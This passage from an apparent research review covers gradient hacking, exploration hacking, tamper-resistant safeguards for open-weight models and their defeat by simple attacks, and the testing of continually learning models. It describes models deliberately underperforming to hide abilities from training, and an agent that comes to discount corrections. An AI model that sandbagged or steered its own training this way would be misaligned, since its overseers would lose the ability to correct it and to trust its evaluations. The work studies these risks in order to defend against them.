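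In *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, Ngo (2022) also doubts that a model could create a lasting barrier, because points where gradient descent gets stuck are rare in networks with very many parameters. He thinks temporary steering is more plausible. If the decision to steer comes from general reasoning that the model also uses for many other things, training may change other parameters substantially before it removes that decision.

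Attempts to build an example by hand have failed. In a reply to Hubinger, one researcher described training a network to misread certain handwritten digits while keeping the gradients on those digits at zero. Fine-tuning still corrected the mistake, though the researcher had not tried very hard. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) also reports a failed attempt, but notes that the failure might reflect its author's lack of creativity.

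Influencing the training data looks like an easier way for a model to steer its updates. Ngo points out that a model that knows certain actions would earn a high reward can avoid them, and training will not reinforce them until the model tries them by chance. Researchers now call this exploration hacking. It needs no ridge in the loss because the model's actions affect the data it trains on, which is the same dependence that E-MAML uses.

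Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, provide the first substantial evidence. They fine-tuned language models to underperform deliberately on certain tasks, and some of these models kept their abilities hidden through further reinforcement learning while still doing well on related tasks. They could detect the behaviour, and fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the missing abilities. They also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they have enough information about their training. These results show that models can think of the strategy and that it can work once a model has been trained to use it, but not that a model has adopted it unprompted and successfully resisted training.

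### Where a self-model becomes necessary

Jang and colleagues divide exploration hacking into abilities that build on one another, starting with a model's awareness that it is in training. We can similarly separate what an outer loop can produce by itself from what requires an explicit self-model.

| Part of the hypothesis | Does it require an explicit self-model? |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs change the data it later learns from | No |
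| The model favours outputs that lead to particular updates | No, if an outer loop has rewarded them |
| The model knows that it is in training and that its outputs affect its updates | Yes |
| The model works out which outputs would bring about the update it wants | Yes |
| The behaviour continues as training goes on | No |

The game against one's past self settles the second row. The policy is a single number, the probability of defecting, with no inputs or memory. It can't contain a description of its training, yet the outer loop trained it to give up present reward for better conditions later. In their main experiments, Jang and colleagues chose the strategy and trained the models to use it, so the models did not have to find it themselves.

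How detailed a self-model has to be depends on the plan. To keep an ability hidden, a model needs only a rough understanding that training reinforces what it tries. Hubinger's model would also have to recognise changes to its own goal. To steer towards a chosen new version of itself, it would need to predict what particular updates would do to it, an ability that has not yet been tested.

An experimenter could test whether a model makes sacrifices out of habit or as part of a plan by changing the rules and telling the model. Suppose a model has learned to make sacrifices now to improve its later data, and the experimenter introduces context swapping so that another model benefits instead. If the outer loop has only trained a habit, the sacrifices should continue until further training removes them. If the model is following a plan, it has a reason to stop as soon as it learns of the swap.

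## What does trained adaptability mean for control over learning after deployment?

Training can make a network easier or harder to change. Whoever runs the outer loop therefore has some control over what later updates can do, even if someone else carries them out. Arnold and colleagues' toy model, which predicts $\hat{y} = abx$, shows how much control that can be. Suppose a starts at 0, so the model predicts zero whatever b is. A user then fine-tunes it on a line with a slope of 3, with a step size of 0.25:

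| Starting value of b | Slope after 1 update | After 3 updates | After 7 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 2.89 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the updates, no test of the three models' predictions could tell them apart. With b = 2, the value MAML produces, the model learns the line in one update. With b = 0, both gradients are zero, so fine-tuning never changes the model. With b = 0.1, the model seems almost unteachable for three updates but has nearly learned the line after seven. Meta-training the model to predict zero after the update would instead give b = 0.

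### Making a model resist harmful updates

Control over learning after deployment matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers can't supervise later updates or recall the weights, and a few steps of fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The developers can still choose the parameters those updates start from.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used meta-learning for this purpose. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with a model that has already had an ordinary safeguard added, such as training that suppresses its knowledge of a hazardous subject. Each round of the outer loop then has four steps:

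1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. At several points along the way, measure how well the safeguard has survived.
3. Apply the resulting slopes to the original parameters, as first-order MAML does.
4. Add the slope of a second loss, which keeps the original model good at ordinary text.

In symbols, the outer loop minimises:

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

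The first term is the tamper-resistance loss after a simulated attack, the second is the loss on ordinary text with no attack, and each λ weights its term. In MAML, both loops minimise the same kind of loss, so the outer loop optimises the starting parameters to make the inner loop succeed. TAR's inner loop simulates the attack, and its outer loop optimises the starting parameters to make that attack fail. MAML's objective also has no equivalent of the second term.

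The choice of tamper-resistance loss was crucial. When the outer loop maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the model for spreading its probability evenly over all possible next tokens after the attack, which eventually hindered the attacker throughout the simulated run.

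They tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing would score 25%. The scores after attack are averages over 24 to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | Unprotected model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best other method after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
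| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

These were by far the best results at the time, but TAR also lowered accuracy in other subjects by 10.6 points on average. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

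Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, but its hazardous biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. An outer loop can therefore make a model hard to teach in one subject while leaving it teachable in another.

### How far the protection reaches

TAR's protection lasted longer than the attacks it had simulated. In one test, the attacker's loss stayed high for 1,000 steps, although the simulated attacks lasted only 64. The protection also lasted longer when the simulated attacks were longer.

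Resistance also depended on the kind of attack. An early version did badly when attackers fine-tuned it on harmless text and then hazardous text, scoring 58.7% on the biosecurity questions afterwards. Once Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulations, the score after the full attack fell to 29.7%.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and another defence, and found that small changes to the tests could make both much less effective. Sometimes a different random order of the fine-tuning data was enough. Tamirisa and colleagues had at first claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but then discovered that a software default had overridden their random seeds, so their tests used only data orders that had occurred in training. After they corrected this, the protection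 held consistently for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000, so some of the original robustness had apparently depended on the order of the attacker's data.

A related method doesn't simulate a whole attack. SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, aims to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary data. A small step of size α on the harmful data changes the ordinary loss by about:

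$$-\alpha\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposite directions. Their inner product is then negative, so each harmful step raises the loss on ordinary text. MAML instead encourages gradients to align.

### Defeat by simple means

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that two simple, well-known methods defeat both TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning. The share of harmful requests that the protected models answered rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test. They counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of a method worked, which favours the attacker. But ten variants chosen in advance achieved, on average, 85% of the rate achieved with the full set.

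TAR and SEAM may have failed because they prepare a model only for fine-tuning. One experiment supports this explanation. Kuo and colleagues built a defence whose inner loop simulates one of the two new methods, and tried it on an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Defence | Success of fine-tuning attacks | Success of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
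| New defence | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and new defence together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

The new defence helped against the method it simulated but not against fine-tuning. TAR helped most against fine-tuning, though it also gave some protection against a method it had never simulated.

However, reliance on simulated updates can't be the whole explanation, because SEAM, which doesn't simulate a sequence of updates, held up worse than TAR in most of the tests. Models with neither defence were usually even more vulnerable, so the defences had failed to remove an existing weakness. Kuo and colleagues attribute that weakness to harmful knowledge from pre-training, which the defences suppress but don't remove, and a defence against learning offers little protection against knowledge the model already has.

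This experiment tested only the version of TAR that preserves refusals, which had given the weaker results in 2024, and its simulated attacks had 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. It therefore doesn't show how the version that suppresses knowledge would have done. But *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of 21 open-weight models, including one protected by TAR, found at least one highly effective attack on each.

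### Making trial updates on copies

The practical way for an operator to find out how a meta-trained language model will change is to copy it, update the copy on realistic data, test the updated copy and then delete it. The model contains no plan that the operator could read. In the toy model, someone who knows the formula can work out what b = 0.1 implies, but there is no such formula for a language model.

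Hossain and colleagues' benchmark gives an idea of the work involved. For each combination of a model and one of nine kinds of tampering, they ran 40 trials with different settings, 7,560 in all. They reported the most harmful result among the trials that kept the model's general ability within 10% of the original. Searching for the worst case matters because a defence can work at one step size and fail at another. They also tested fine-tuning on harmless data, since ordinary customisation can weaken safeguards by accident.

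The result also depends on when the copy is tested. With b = 0.1, the model would seem almost impossible to teach if the trial stopped after three updates. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, therefore monitors a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

A single trial can be cheap. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a fairly small model cost about $200 in total. The largest models are hundreds of times bigger, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how such costs grow with model size.

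The number of trials needed is a more basic difficulty. If 300 trial updates on randomly chosen users' texts all pass, an operator can be 95% confident that fewer than one such update in a hundred would fail. To be equally confident that fewer than one in a million would fail, the operator would need about three million trials, all of them passing. For a model like TTT-E2E, which updates itself separately on every text, even a very low failure rate could affect many users.

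Random trials are also weak evidence about what happens when a user searches for a harmful update. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks they have tested, as manufacturers do with safes. One security rating, for example, means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly specify the data, update rules and number of steps that a model has withstood.

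### Restricting, reversing and retesting

Operators can also restrict which parameters may change. TTT-E2E keeps most of its layers fixed, and REGRAD changes only an adapter. But a small change to the parameters can have a large effect on behaviour, and Hossain and colleagues note that adapters have made it easier to remove safeguards. These restrictions also limit what the model can learn.

The clearer benefit of a restriction is that it makes changes easier to undo. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, point out that an operator can remove a separate module and leave the base model as it was. To undo an update spread through the model's own layers, the operator needs a complete copy of the model saved before the update. They add that when updates are meant to be temporary, the operator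 may also need to verify that the original weights have been restored.

Reversing unwanted changes by restoring last week's model also removes everything useful the model has learned since then. It doesn't undo what users have already done based on the model's answers, or change copies that people have downloaded.

An operator also has to notice when something has gone wrong, which requires retesting old abilities as well as the one the update was meant to improve. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, studied agents that keep a language model's weights frozen and learn by changing their own prompts, memory or code. In one experiment, an agent first practised tasks in which it had to ask users for missing details, then moved on to tasks in which users had supplied everything and unnecessary questions counted against it. With a method that rewrites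 part of the prompt, success on the first kind of task rose 15.5 points during practice, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained at the end.

Another method kept an edit only if it improved the score on validation examples of the current task. The agent learned three very different kinds of task in turn. Its success on the first rose by 8.9 points, then fell by about half that amount as it learned the other two. These agents changed instructions and code instead of weights, but an operator who tested weight updates only on the latest task would be just as likely to miss such losses.

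Chen and colleagues thought testing after every update would take too much computation, so they tested after every 50 tasks. In their longest experiment, each round of testing took 1,600 attempts, with eight attempts at each of 50 problems in each of four kinds of task. Testing after each of the 200 tasks would have taken 320,000 attempts. Testing less often takes less computation but leaves more time for a harmful change to affect users.

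Keeping records of the meta-training tasks takes far fewer resources, and TAR shows why they are useful. After releasing their first models, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a dataset meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained a significant amount of hazardous material, which had unintentionally made the models vulnerable. They cleaned the data, retrained the models and no longer observed the problem. They could trace it because they knew what was in the training data. Anyone else would need a record of the data, the simulated updates and the random seeds. Such a record helps an operator choose which trial updates to run, but the operator still has to run them.

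### Teachability and continual learning

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that safety tests usually examine the wrong thing, because a test of present behaviour can't certify an agent that may change how it learns. The agent must also stay teachable, they say, meaning that it can still take in corrections, new constraints and new goals after any series of permitted self-modifications.

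An agent might learn both from rewards for completing tasks and from people's corrections. If corrections tend to reduce its reward, it may gradually give them less weight, even without intending to resist anyone. Each new correction would then change it less, while it continued to improve at its tasks and pass familiar safety tests.

Their evidence for this is slight. In a small experiment that they call a toy illustration, they trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and another for longer, and the two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. When they then gave each the same correction, accuracy on new examples rose by 0.50 points in the first and 0.44 in the second. That 0.06-point difference is far smaller than the variation between runs, which was over 0.3 points. Neither classifier modified itself, so the experiment doesn't test the paper's main claim about self-modifying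 agents.

Their proposed tests are more useful. An auditor could give a model a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes, or check whether it can unlearn a behaviour from a limited number of examples. A system could then reject any self-modification that reduces the model's ability to be corrected below a set level, provided the model can't alter the rule. The tests would again be trial updates on copies of the model, with corrections as the data.

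One objection is that this is just continual learning, the long-established study of systems that learn new tasks over time without forgetting old ones. Recent work supports this objection. Chen and colleagues' definition of a continual learner covers self-modifying agents. They measured such agents' plasticity (how much they learn) and stability (how much they keep), as is usual in the field, and found the familiar trade-off between the two. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) classifies even Gödel machines, which can rewrite their own learning procedure, as continual learners. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates agents that influence their own training data from agents that modify themselves directly, but uses one formal definition for both.

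Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept that continual learning can formally describe some self-modifications, but say that researchers in that field usually treat the learning method as fixed or controlled from outside, whereas a self-modifying agent can change it. This distinction matters for Irie and colleagues' self-referential matrix, which keeps changing its own update rule. It matters much less for MAML or TTT-E2E, where the update rule stays in the training code, and continual learning describes those systems well enough.

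Even when a system's update rule is fixed, auditors have good reason to test corrections separately from other learning. After TAR training, a model learned economics normally but resisted learning hazardous biology. In principle, similar training could produce a model that learns new tasks easily but resists safety corrections. Measuring how easily the model learns on average would not reveal this resistance, so an auditor would have to try correcting it.

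Tamper resistance can also make legitimate changes harder. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that users with harmless aims may get a model that performs poorly if their fine-tuning data contains hazardous material. In the toy model, setting b = 0 prevents all learning, good or bad. If a developer makes an open-weight model hard to change, other people may be unable to fix its faults.

### When the tasks change

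Afdideh and colleagues propose that developers who use meta-learning in regulated products should have to document the task distribution they used for meta-training and validate the model again whenever that distribution changes.

The example with a flat and a steep task shows why the task distribution deserves this attention. With equal numbers of the two tasks, MAML learns a starting point of 0.1. If a developer made nine in ten tasks steep and repeated the meta-training, the starting point would move to 0.5, and every later update would begin from there. Training on the new mix would take no more computation than training on the old one.

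Current rules could easily miss such a change. The EU's AI Act may require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but Afdideh and colleagues say that the Act doesn't define fine-tuning in technical terms. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models set a threshold for modifications at a third of the original training computation. Legal scholars have objected to this threshold because some techniques change behaviour substantially with almost no computation.

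The US Food and Drug Administration has a more suitable approach, which lets medical device manufacturers describe planned changes in advance in a "predetermined change control plan". Afdideh and colleagues think this could work for scheduled retraining or for a fixed list of new tasks. A model that learns indefinitely from whatever data arrives can change in ways no one can specify in advance, so it may also need continuous monitoring. Afdideh and colleagues also cite audits of past submissions to the agency, which found that manufacturers often left out technical details needed to assess a change.

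A rule that covers any change in the task distribution would be too strict for a developer who adds data every day, since most additions would hardly matter. It would also miss some serious changes, such as a larger step size, which can eliminate MAML's advantage even when the tasks stay the same. Users' tasks can also drift away from an unchanged meta-training distribution, which weakens the statistical case for expecting helpful updates.

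A better plan would specify a range of tasks, step sizes and numbers of updates, and require the developer to run trial updates across that range before release. Small changes within the range would need only routine retesting, but anything outside it would need new trials. The operator would have to compare incoming data with the tasks in the plan, which could be difficult where privacy rules limit access to users' data. The plan would work best for models that run on a company's servers, because people who download a model choose their own data and update rule.
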